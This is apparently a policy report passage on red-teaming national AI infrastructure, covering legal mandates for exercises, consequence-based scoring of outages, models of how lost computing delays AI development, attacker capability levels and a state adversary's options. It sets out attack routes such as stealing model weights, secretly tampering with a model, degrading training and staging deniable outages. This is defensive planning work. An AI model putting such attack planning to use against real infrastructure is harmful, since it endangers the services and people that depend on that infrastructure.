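AI still has no critical-infrastructure designation in the United States, though industry groups were lobbying for one in November 2026 (Boguslaw, 2026, *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*). Banerjee and Aarne's second trigger for compulsion would therefore apply to no company through an AI designation today, which leaves large federal contracts as the usable trigger. The wider system is also unsettled, because the Trump administration abolished the previous framework for cooperation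 between government and infrastructure operators in 2025 and DHS proposed a replacement only in July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*).

The US government has a program that tests AI companies' models. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate their unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. These evaluations do not test the companies' own networks and buildings, though news reports call them "security testing". Still, the agreements mean the government already has a relationship with five likely candidates for a pilot.

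In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime, so a red team needs the owner's permission. The government classed data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. That status brings official support in an emergency but does not give the government power to attack a site as a test. A bill ministers introduced in Parliament in November 2025 would regulate the cybersecurity of large data centers. The country's AI Security Institute, like CAISI, evaluates models by agreement with their developers.

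The European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity covers cloud and data-center companies, and it requires member states to give their authorities the power to inspect and audit these companies and run security scans on them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test those models adversarially and protect the physical infrastructure behind them, but the developers do the testing themselves.

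Finance has the closest thing to compulsory red-teaming. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, regulators select important financial firms, which must then undergo an attack modeled on real adversaries at least every three years. Contracts for critical or important services must require technology suppliers to cooperate, and several firms can test a shared supplier together. These requirements reach cloud companies through their customers, and a government could set similar ones for its ministries' AI suppliers. National security remains each member state's responsibility, so an exercise that simulates a hostile state would normally need a national mandate.

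### The companies' objections

Companies have good reason to worry about their secrets, because a red team may see model weights, unreleased research and customers' data, and its report describes how to break in. Gekker and colleagues suggest security-cleared assessors, limits on who sees which details and strict rules for handling data, and they argue that secrecy should not be grounds for vetoing what the team examines. These measures are reasonable, but they depend on the government keeping its own files safe. According to Security Magazine, Eligible Receiver 97 uncovered foreign spies already inside the Pentagon's networks. The most sensitive details should therefore stay on the company's premises, where cleared officials can read them, and the government should keep only what it needs to follow up.

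Good procedures are less useful for settling liability. If the team causes an outage, customers may sue the company. If the team finds a flaw that the company does not repair, its report may become evidence of negligence after a real attack. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share threat information with the government, but Congress let it lapse in September 2025 and then extended it only until September 30, 2026. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, called for its renewal because the protection encourages companies to take part. But a law about sharing information may not cover damage done during a test. The government should agree in writing to pay for such damage, and the legislature may have to decide whether plaintiffs can use the team's report in court.

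Delay matters to companies that compete on release speed. Banerjee and Aarne accept that an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing, and they would use separate test systems for attacks on models. That answers most of the objection but makes the tests less realistic. Staff time is a smaller concern, and the parties can schedule tests around a major release.

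The most difficult objection to answer is companies' fear of the government itself. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a security risk, although the company was cooperating with CAISI's evaluations, and federal judges backed the decision the following month. An analyst told CIO Dive that the case proves a company can cooperate and still face sanctions. Other companies will wonder what the government might do with a list of their weaknesses. The usual reply is to keep the testers separate from the regulators and to promise that findings will not lead to penalties. A later administration could break such a promise, so a statute would protect companies much better than a letter. The promise should not cover a company that refuses to repair a dangerous flaw.

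Closer cooperation worries other people too. Boguslaw reports that AI industry groups have spent months pushing for companies and federal law enforcement to share information on US citizens more widely, as public mistrust of AI companies and data centers grows. A program that tests data centers against sabotage could easily start collecting files on local protesters, so the mandate should forbid this.

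### What the mandate should contain

The order should come from an official who can instruct every agency involved. For an exercise that spans chips, power, water and cloud services, that probably means the head of government or a minister acting on the head's behalf. The written mandate should contain at least the following:

- the name of the official who orders the exercise, and the legal authority for each kind of action in it
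- the purpose, stated as the harm the government wants to prevent, so that the team is not confined to a list of famous sites
- the signed consent or legal basis for every owner whose systems the team may touch, including landlords and suppliers, and a list of what is off limits
- the members of the control group, who can stop the exercise at any time, and the requirement that they approve written rules of engagement before any live test
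- a way for guards or police to confirm the identity of a team member they catch, which would have spared Marshall some trouble
- the party that pays for damage, and the legal protection that the company and the team members have
- the people who may see the findings, where they may keep them and when they must destroy them, with a ban on using them for penalties (except where a company refuses to repair a dangerous flaw) or for gathering information on the public
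- the office to alert at once if the team comes across a real intruder
- the recipients of the final report and its due date, because the DoD Inspector General found more than a decade ago that Pentagon red teams wrote incomplete reports and did not always send them to the right offices
- the person responsible for repairs at each organization, and a budget for repairs and retests
- an expiry date, after which the team needs a new mandate

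## Deciding which losses would matter most

The mandate has to name a harm, and officials should choose it before anyone starts looking for flaws. A national AI service has thousands of flaws, and the lists that scanners produce automatically usually rank them by technical severity, with little regard for what the country would lose. A serious bug in a data center's visitor-parking system can rank above a minor one in the controller that runs the cooling pumps. A team that starts from an unacceptable outcome, such as a month without cooling, and works backwards will reach the pump controller early. It can ignore the parking system unless the two share a network.

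### Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering

Idaho National Laboratory, a research center of the US Department of Energy, has turned this approach into a method. Its researchers began studying digital threats to infrastructure in the late 1990s and spent years finding and fixing vulnerabilities in energy systems. They concluded that patching every flaw was impossible, according to *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025). In 2016 the laboratory put $300,000 into an alternative called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE).

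CCE assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get in. The laboratory's guide, *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020), and its companion volumes specify that the adversary already has every password, understands the equipment and can afford the necessary tools and engineers. Nobody can settle how likely a hostile state is to break in, so assuming a break-in avoids a long argument and lets the team work out what an intruder could do. The work then has four phases.

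**Rank the consequences.** Engineers and security staff agree on a threshold, for example any outage on the transmission system that costs more than $1 million to repair. They list events that would cross it, including kinds that storms, human error or engineering failures have caused before, and drop any that an attacker could not cause through computers. Each remaining event gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on six criteria, which the team weights by importance. With the guide's example weights, the formula is:

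severity = (3 × area + 3 × duration + 3 × breadth + 2 × integrity + 2 × safety + 1 × cost) ÷ 70

Area is the amount of service lost. Breadth is how widely the organization uses the technology under attack, which matters because a fault in thousands of devices takes longer to repair. Integrity is whether the owner can trust the system after restoring it. The highest possible total is 70.

The guide's worked example is an accident at an unnamed power plant. A power interruption disabled the control system, two oil pumps failed to start, and the lack of lubrication wrecked a steam turbine. Repairs cost $12 million and lost income came to $30 million. The event gets the full 5 points for duration but only 1 for area, because the utility could supply its customers from elsewhere. Its total is 38 out of 70, or 54%.

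To map the systems, the team begins with the component that would have to fail and traces everything it depends on, including contractors, suppliers and maintenance routines. It looks for "unverified trust", places where people or machines rely on something that nobody checks. The finished file would be very useful to an attacker, so the team needs a plan to protect it before collecting anything. Freeman and colleagues warn that individually harmless facts can become sensitive when combined. For example, a job advertisement asking for experience with one manufacturer's controllers reveals which controllers the company uses.

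**The team next works out how an adversary could cause the event.** It writes plausible attack scenarios, noting what the attacker would have to know, reach and do. Some of the information will be held by the company's vendors or available in public filings. The scenarios usually share a few steps, and defenders should concentrate on these choke points. In one case that Oberhaus describes, the laboratory and a natural gas company asked how an attacker could cut the gas supply enough to affect power plants. They analyzed thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital systems.

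The best repair makes the outcome impossible to cause through computers. The guide's example is a storage tank with a computer-controlled pump. If overfilling the tank would be a disaster, the owner can install a separate float switch that physically cuts the pump's power when the liquid gets too high. Even an intruder who controls every computer on the site then can't overfill the tank. The guide calls such measures protections. Where no protection is practical, the team uses mitigations, which help the owner detect an attack, respond to it or recover from it.

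The laboratory has carried out more than 35 engagements with utilities and defense installations, and the program has received over $40 million in federal funding since 2018. The first trial, with Florida Power and Light, changed how that utility runs its digital systems. These figures come from the laboratory, and they don't show how often CCE found something the owner had missed, or whether a good flaw list would have found it too. Without that evidence, the case for the method depends mostly on its logic.

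A government would have to change CCE in two ways before using it on AI infrastructure. It should keep events that require a physical attack, since drones have done more lasting damage to data centers than the known software faults have. It should also be wary of the scope rule that lets a company leave out anything it doesn't control, such as its water supply. The rule is practical for a company, but a government that followed it would exclude the dependencies that no single company is responsible for.

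### An invented hospital service

Suppose a country's hospitals use an AI model to read doctors' referral letters and decide how soon each patient needs an appointment. The model receives 40,000 letters a day and has capacity for 50,000, split equally between two data centers. The health ministry decides that it can't accept urgent patients waiting weeks longer than they should. Its team raises the weight for safety from 2 to 3, which makes the maximum score 75, and scores four events.

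| Event | Area (×3) | Duration (×3) | Breadth (×3) | Integrity (×2) | Safety (×3) | Cost (×1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire destroys one data center; rented machines replace it in two days | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 (33%) |
| The login service that both sites use fails for eight days | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 55 (73%) |
| A tampered model marks some urgent letters as routine for six weeks | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 61 (81%) |
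| A thief copies the model's weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 (12%) |

The fire is the most expensive event and comes third. Since the numbers are invented, this order is no evidence about real services.

The team then takes the login service through the other phases. In mapping, the team finds that every program at both sites has to confirm its identity with this one small service, which a contractor runs. An adversary could stop the referral service through the contractor without touching either data center. The ministry's equivalent of the float switch is to let each site keep working for a month on the identities it has already confirmed. The tampered model has no such simple remedy. The ministry could have doctors read a random 1% of the letters, or 400 a day, and compare their judgment with the model's. This is only a mitigation, because it may catch the tampering but can't prevent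 it.

The scoring can also mislead. In the guide's example, the top band for an interruption of supply to customers starts at five days, so a week and six months receive the same score. The Bahrain outage lasted for months, so a scale for data centers needs higher bands. Adding the points together is also a problem, because under the guide's weights an event that killed people and had no other effect would score 10 out of 70. Officials should be able to declare an outcome unacceptable regardless of its total score.

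Team members will disagree about scores, and Freeman and colleagues recommend discussing the outliers and recording everyone's reasons. For example, the only person who gives the login service a 5 may also be the only one who has had to restart it. The organization's leaders then have to accept the final list, because without their support the team will struggle to get the documents and staff time it needs for later phases.

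### Capacity lost and time to restore

Six criteria are a lot for a first sorting of perhaps fifty events. A simpler measure needs only two numbers:

harm = share of capacity lost × time to restore it

The fire removes half the capacity for two days, a loss of one capacity-day. The login failure removes all of it for eight days, a loss of eight capacity-days. A cooling fault that removes a fifth of the capacity for 60 days causes a loss of 12 capacity-days, more than either. If capacity returns gradually, the team can add up the share missing on each day.

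The measure needs a correction for spare capacity. After the cooling fault, the service can still handle 40,000 letters a day, as many as arrive, so no patient waits longer. The eight-day login failure leaves 320,000 letters unread. Once the service is back, it can handle 50,000 letters a day, but 40,000 of those are new, so the backlog shrinks by only 10,000 a day. Clearing it takes 32 days, so the failure disrupts appointments for 40 days in total.

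Even with that correction, the measure misses some kinds of harm, including loss of trust and theft. The tampered model runs at full capacity, so it scores zero until someone discovers the tampering. Doctors may then refuse to use even a clean replacement, and engineers cannot predict how long that will last. Theft also scores zero, because the owner loses no capacity. The harm from theft depends on what the thief gains, which needs a separate estimate.

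The third is the effect on services that depend on AI. Losing ten capacity-days would be an annoyance for a company that generates advertising pictures, but the same loss at the referral service could lead to deaths. When Ukraine's drones hit Yandex, the failures disrupted glucose monitoring for people with diabetes, which a count of servers would not have shown. A ministry can use the simple measure to sort outages, but it should judge theft, tampering and the most critical services separately.

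### How far lost computing delays a country

The hospital service only has to read letters, but a country that develops its own AI may also want to know how far losing its data centers would set that work back. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* (2026) describes a model that estimates this. The study is part of a debate about whether rival states could deter each other from building superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all mental work) by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

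The model has four inputs:

- **A target**, in effective compute, which is the amount of physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the computing doubles the effective compute. The targets correspond to AI that can take over AI research completely and to superintelligence.
- **A forecast of chip supply** from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, together with Epoch AI's data on each country's share. Dean expected the world's AI computing to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027.
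- **A forecast of software progress** from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which more computing and more capable AI researchers both speed up the improvement of algorithms.
- **An attack**, which removes a share of a country's computing, its supply of new chips or both, once or repeatedly.

The delay is how much later the country reaches the target with the attack than without it. The main assumptions are that the attack destroys only computing, so researchers and their algorithms survive, and that the country keeps building data centers at the planned pace, with the government paying if investors won't.

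Destroying 50–90% of a country's existing computing has very little effect on the timeline. As a simplified example, suppose a country has 100 units of computing, plans to grow 2.25-fold a year, and loses 90 units in an attack while new chips keep arriving on schedule. It is back to 100 units in less than ten months. After one year it has 135 units instead of the planned 225, and after three years about 1,049 instead of 1,139. The shortfall stays at 90 units, but it shrinks from 90% of the plan to 8%.

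Losing chip production is worse. If the same country keeps all its computing but gets no new chips for two years, it has 100 units at the end instead of 506. In the study, the longest delay from losing production is nearly ten times the longest from losing existing computing. Losing production makes little difference close to the target, though, because the country has already installed most of the computing it needs. Losing both together doesn't lengthen the maximum delay much, but the effect lasts until later in the country's development. Repeated destruction of new capacity causes much longer delays. Even so, no scenario delays superintelligence by more than three years if the attack comes in the last year before it. The study's rough overall range is one to five years.

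A government can also make up much of the loss by concentrating the surviving computing in one company. In the study, the government gives the leading company 90% of what remains, and the company uses all of it for research. Suppose the company was using 20 of the country's 100 units and an attack destroys 70. A proportional share of the remaining 30 would be 6 units, but 90% is 27, more than the company had before the attack. In the model, this step nearly cancels the combined loss of existing computing and chip production. If only chip production is lost, the company can end up ahead of where it would have been without the attack. But every other user then has to share the remaining 10%, so the hospitals lose their referral service because of the government's decision rather than the attack itself.

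The study partly supports the claim that the most damaging weaknesses are not the obvious ones. Existing data centers are the most visible part of the system, and losing them once matters less than most people would expect. But losing chip production matters more, and that is also an obvious weakness.

### Do the forecasts hold?

Dean's supply forecast has been fairly accurate so far. He expected the world to have computing power equal to 18 million Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the amount of computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may be slowing, but the evidence for a further slowdown is not statistically significant. Dean expects growth in chip production to fall from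 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold after 2027, when factories run short of capacity to make silicon wafers.

A slowdown would make attacks on existing computing more damaging. If the computing of the country in the simplified calculation grows only 1.5-fold a year, the country needs 19 months to get back to 100 units, and after three years it is still 27% below its plan instead of 8%.

The assumption that building continues on schedule is harder to accept. The study acknowledges that investors and insurers might well avoid data centers after an attack. New chips also need a working building to go into. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave cut the time between receiving chips and using them from about three months to a few weeks during 2025, but it was installing them in buildings that already worked. More than six months after the Gulf strikes, Amazon was still replacing equipment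 in the UAE.

Most countries also can't count on the flow of new chips that the model assumes for the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the US share of the AI computing supplied since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. A small country that imports all its chips and loses one of its two data centers would have to wait behind much larger customers for replacements. The loss could last for years, and the model's most reassuring result wouldn't apply.

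Concentration works only while other companies use most of the computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. It also calculates that the two leading companies' combined share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years if their computing kept growing a third faster than the total. In the example above, a company that used 60 of the 100 units before the attack would have 27 afterward, even with the government's help, which is less than half of what it had.

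The software forecast is less reliable. The AI Futures Project writes that only some of its model's settings come from data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". When it rebuilt its earlier model in 2025, its forecast for the full automation of coding moved by about three to five years, which is as long as the delays the sabotage study is meant to measure. Some of this error cancels out because the delay is the difference between two runs with the same settings, but an error about how much research depends on computing would not cancel.

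Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make a very different assumption about that dependence. In their model, better algorithms come from spending on computing, so software can't advance rapidly on its own. The length of task that AI can complete then grows in proportion to computing. If they are right, a long interruption in chip supply would do much more harm than the sabotage study suggests. The effect of a single loss of existing computing would still fade, because that result requires only that new chips arrive.

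METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is only a limited check on the sabotage study, because it forecasts the time until AI can do nearly all AI research but not how fast progress would be afterwards. The short delays in the sabotage study depend on that later period, when automated researchers improve algorithms quickly enough to make up for missing chips.

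*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that sabotage would slow AI progress rather than stop it for good, because some advances don't depend on large clusters in particular places. A government can reasonably plan for lost computing to cause a delay, but it should not rely on that delay lasting any particular number of years.

### Recovery before walls

In the study, the effect of an attack depends more on how quickly the defender can replace lost computing capacity than on how much the attacker destroys. Defenders may therefore benefit more from spare equipment, tested backups and other places to run their work than from stronger walls around the original site.

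To compare the two for the hospital service, suppose the login service has a 10% chance each year of an eight-day failure, an expected loss of 0.8 capacity-days a year. A spare login service that staff can start within a day would reduce this to 0.1. Better barriers would have to cut the chance of failure from 10% to 1.25% to achieve the same reduction. The spare also helps whether the cause is a hostile state, a fire or a mistake by the contractor, while a barrier stops only the attacks its designers anticipated.

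This approach and CCE suit different problems, although they seem to contradict each other. CCE prefers protections that make an event impossible and treats recovery as a fallback. A float switch works because there is only one pump to cut off. A data center can stop working in dozens of ways, and no single device blocks them all, so the ability to recover is worth more there. A backup cannot undo the theft of model weights, so barriers around the weights deserve most of the money. Recovering from tampering requires a clean copy of the model that the attacker could not have reached, and a way to prove that the copy is clean.

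Estimates of recovery time need testing too. Amazon first estimated that recovery in the UAE would take several hours. An operator who promises to restore a service in two days should have to do it in a rehearsal, starting from the backups and without the staff who built the system. The government should also decide in advance who gets the surviving computers first. The hospitals need to know where they rank, because that determines how many people they must keep trained to sort letters by hand.

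## Describing the adversary and listing its options

Consequence-driven engineering assumes an attacker who already has every password. This assumption helps planners decide which losses matter, but it doesn't help a red team choose which attacks to rehearse, because an attacker who can do anything could carry out all of them. A real state is limited by its budget, its deadline and the consequences it fears. Planners therefore specify the adversary's capabilities and goals, then list its options.

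### Five levels of attacker

The operational capacity scale comes from RAND (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts to study how to protect model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with | Examples |
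|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access | Criminal gangs, disgruntled employees |
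| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access that a state has built up over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The difference between a state and a criminal gang is larger than their budgets suggest. A state team (OC4) has only ten times the budget of a criminal gang (OC3), but it can also intercept communications and work under legal cover. RAND adds that an attack costs such a state much less than its full price, because the state has already paid for the tools and reuses them often.

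A level describes a single operation, not a country's overall capability. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At the full $10 million each, 100 operations would cost $1 billion, as much as a single OC5 operation. The health ministry in the invented referral service example should therefore plan for OC4. It needs to worry about OC5 only if its service is among the few things a top state most wants to attack. Repeated attempts also raise the attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89%.

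State attackers can also use amateur methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate how feasible each route of attack was at each level, and several were feasible even at OC1. These included exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, which succeed because of the defender's mistakes. An OC4 team may use one of these obvious routes, which counts somewhat against the claim that the worst weaknesses are hidden. But eight of the 38 routes in RAND's 2024 study were probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5. That study's ratings are less certain for strong attackers, because its experts agreed much less about them than about weak ones.

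Both studies are about theft, and the OC scale fits other attacks less well. A drone strike may cost less than an OC4 hacking operation, but fear of retaliation usually prevents it. A specification that gave only an OC level would leave this out.

### The nuclear industry's fixed attacker

Nuclear regulators use a design-basis threat instead of a scale. This is a fixed, written description of the adversary that a site must be able to defeat. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide for governments, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), explains how to write one. The government gathers information from global, regional and national sources, works out the intentions and capabilities of likely adversaries, and writes a statement that operators use to design their security. For less dangerous materials, it can write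 a simpler statement and prescribe the security measures itself.

US rules have included design-basis threats since 1979. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, requires nuclear plants to defend against these threats "with high assurance". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, the threat descriptions cover the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics, but the details are secret. Critics wanted them to include larger and more sophisticated attacks. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that a later revision covered attacks by land, water and internet, but not by air.

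The US requirement does not cover hostile states. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) exempts applicants for a reactor license from designing against attack by an enemy of the country, "whether a foreign government or other person". The same exemption appears in a second part of the federal code, which CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts* reproduces as it stood in May 2026. The exemption is partly reasonable, because no power company can defeat an army. But a government that copies the nuclear rules for AI data centers cannot assume it has dealt with OC4 and OC5.

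A government can copy the idea of a dividing line. For example, it could require operators to defeat an OC3 attacker on their own and an OC4 attacker with official help. The government would take responsibility for OC5 and military attacks, but operators would still have to show that they can recover. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect that companies may need government help against the top two levels. A few sites may justify stronger protection. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design meant to protect models from the most advanced states, but it limits connectivity and prevents operators from freely changing the software, which few commercial cloud customers would accept.

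A fixed description of the attacker gives a red team a clear test, because the site either stops that attacker or fails to. But operators may prepare for nothing else. A data center built to stop the attacker in the American nuclear description could pass every test and still burn down in a drone attack like those in the Gulf. A red team should spend part of its time on attackers outside the official description.

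For the referral service, the ministry's specification might fit on one page:

- **Aim:** a neighboring state wants concessions in a border dispute without starting a war.
- **Resources:** up to OC4.
- **Access:** one cooperative employee at the contractor that runs the login service. In the exercise, the red team would receive this as granted access.
- **Limits:** the neighbor will not cause deaths that investigators could trace to it.
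- **Deadline:** it wants results before an election in nine months.
- **Evidence:** every line carries a note saying whether it rests on intelligence, past behavior or a guess.

### Would rivals sabotage each other's AI?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument about motive. The paper argues that a state that builds superintelligence could dominate every other state if it keeps control of it, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Its rivals are threatened either way, so they will disable the project before it is finished. If every state knows this, none has much reason to race ahead. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War.

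They expect attackers to climb a ladder:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies read a developer's communications and learn what to target.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run or make equipment fail more often. Training is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the developer may blame bad luck.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** Hackers visibly disrupt a data center's cooling or power.
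4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or other weapons hit data centers or power plants, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this is probably unnecessary.
5. **Broader hostilities.** The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state probably couldn't protect itself by burying its data centers. Construction would take three to five times as long, and hackers and insiders could still get in. To keep the standoff between rival states stable, the paper recommends that they explain their escalation ladders to each other, build data centers far from cities and accept inspections.

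Most of the critics cited here accept that rivals might have a motive for sabotage, but doubt that the threat of sabotage would produce a stable standoff.

**Red lines.** A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* calls this a "salami slicing" problem, since no single step is large enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he expects would take months and be visible to rivals. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counters that even vague lines can deter. For example, Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but it is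 still careful.

A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI development has to know what the rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centers are easy to count but may be poor measures of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing than its US competitors. A state could also see a rival stockpiling chips just for a national cloud service and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence. More spying might help, but the rival could treat it as an escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

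**Effect.** MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it, because developers can go back to a saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. This agrees with the estimates that destroying computing capacity would cause a delay of a few years.

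**Escalation.** Wildeford and Delaney, building partly on a critique by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, argue that the victim could deter the sabotage itself. US nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer to risk American dominance than nuclear war. In a reply under their essay, a commenter who appears to be one of the paper's authors accepts that MAIM is less stable than nuclear deterrence but says the essay overstates the difficulties. The commenter adds that stealing a model is also sabotage in a sense, because it narrows the gap between rivals.

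Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. He presents the estimates as his own judgments.

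A red team can ignore the theory's last step, whether the United States backs down, because the data center has already been attacked by then. Without that step, Delaney's figures give a 42% chance of serious sabotage. Espionage depends on even less of the theory, since a state that only wants to catch up has reason enough to steal.

Wildeford and Delaney had written that the world saw missile strikes on data centers as "beyond the pale", but in 2026 Iran and Ukraine carried out drone strikes on them. Neither country was trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence, and both were already at war, so the strikes are weak evidence for MAIM. They do show that a state may attack a data center for ordinary military reasons. That motive matters more to most countries, which have no superintelligence project for a rival to fear.

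### Building the table of options

For each loss that officials have ranked, the team lists in the table every way the adversary could cause it, including ways that involve no hacking. The team can draw on *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), which says a country needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers for AI, and notes that an adversary can attack these through economic pressure, diplomacy and propaganda as well as by force. For instance, the adversary could amplify local anger at a new data center or at the power and water projects that would supply it. Delaney's list adds physical sabotage by hired criminals and the killing of leading researchers, neither of which is on the ladder by Hendrycks and colleagues.

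The team then rates each option from the adversary's point of view. The ratings below are illustrative. Cost means money and staff only, and an option is reversible if the attacker can stop the harm as part of a deal.

| Option | Main aim | Cost | Deniability | Reversibility | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal models or research | Catch up | Low to medium | High | None | Months |
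| Tamper secretly with a model | Influence or mislead its users | Medium to high | High | Partial | Months to years |
| Quietly degrade equipment or training | Delay | Medium | High | Usually good | Weeks to months |
| Stir up opposition to new sites | Slow expansion | Low | High | Poor | Years |
| Withhold chips, materials or services | Apply pressure | Medium, through lost trade | None | Good | Weeks to years |
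| Hire criminals to damage a site | Disrupt | Low | Medium | Poor | Weeks |
| Disrupt power or cooling by open cyberattack | Disrupt and show resolve | Medium | Low | Usually good | Hours, after months of preparation |
| Strike with drones or missiles | Destroy capacity | Low to high | Very low | None | Hours |

Comparing the table with the specification rules out some options. The neighbor in the border dispute has nine months, so a campaign against new data centers would be too slow. It also wants something to trade, which favors harm it can stop. The team should keep a record of each rejected option and the reason, because a change of government or the start of a war could make the option viable again.

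### Why a cheap, deniable attack may be the better choice

Defenders tend to rank attacks by how much they would destroy. The attacker also has to consider what happens to it afterward. A simple way to compare options is:

value to the attacker = chance of success × gain − cost − chance of identification × harm from retaliation

Suppose the neighbor is considering two attacks on the referral service. The first is a drone strike on both data centers, which has a 90% chance of success and would gain the neighbor 100 points if it succeeded. It would use 5 points of resources, and because everybody would know who did it, the neighbor would lose 120 points to retaliation. The strike is worth 90 − 5 − 120 = −35. The second is to make the login service fail in a way that looks like an accident. This has only a 50% chance of success, would gain 30 points if it succeeded and would use 2 points of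 resources. There is a 20% chance that investigators identify the neighbor, which would then lose 40 points to retaliation. This attack is worth 15 − 2 − 8 = 5, so the neighbor does better with the weaker attack.

If the two countries are already at war, further retaliation might subtract only 10 from the value of either attack. The strike is then worth 75 and the login failure 11, so the attacker would now prefer the strike. This fits what happened in the Gulf and in Russia, where attackers at war chose large, visible buildings.

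The worst weaknesses are more likely to be the less obvious ones in peacetime than in wartime. In peacetime, an adversary has a reason to look for weaknesses whose failure would pass for an accident, and these will often be hard to spot. In wartime, that reason largely disappears. A government should therefore prepare at least two versions of the table, including one for peacetime and one for wartime.

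Since the inputs are guesses, the team should check how much they can change before the ranking of the attacks changes. In this example, the strike becomes the better option if the adversary would lose less than 80 from retaliation. If half the team thinks the loss would be 60, the exercise should include both attacks.

Deniability has a drawback for the attacker too. The neighbor wants concessions, but a ministry that blames its contractor for the outage has no reason to make any. The neighbor would have to hint that it was responsible, and so give up some deniability. The theory of mutual sabotage has the same difficulty, because a threat deters only if the other side knows who is making it. Secret attacks therefore suit an adversary that wants delay or information better than one that wants to win concessions or deter.

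### Mirror-imaging

All these ratings depend on how the adversary thinks, but it is defenders who fill in the table. They can make the mistake of assuming that the adversary reasons as they do, which is called mirror-imaging. For example, a defender who spent $4 billion on a data hall may assume that the adversary also considers it the most valuable target, when the adversary would rather embarrass the government a week before an election.

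The debate about MAIM carries the same risk. American planners who find the argument convincing may assume that planners in Beijing do too. Delaney notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, China might not sabotage an American project even when the theory predicts that it would. MIRI wants the theory to take more account of Chinese perceptions, values and attitudes to risk. Treating China as a single actor is also a simplification, since people within a government disagree.

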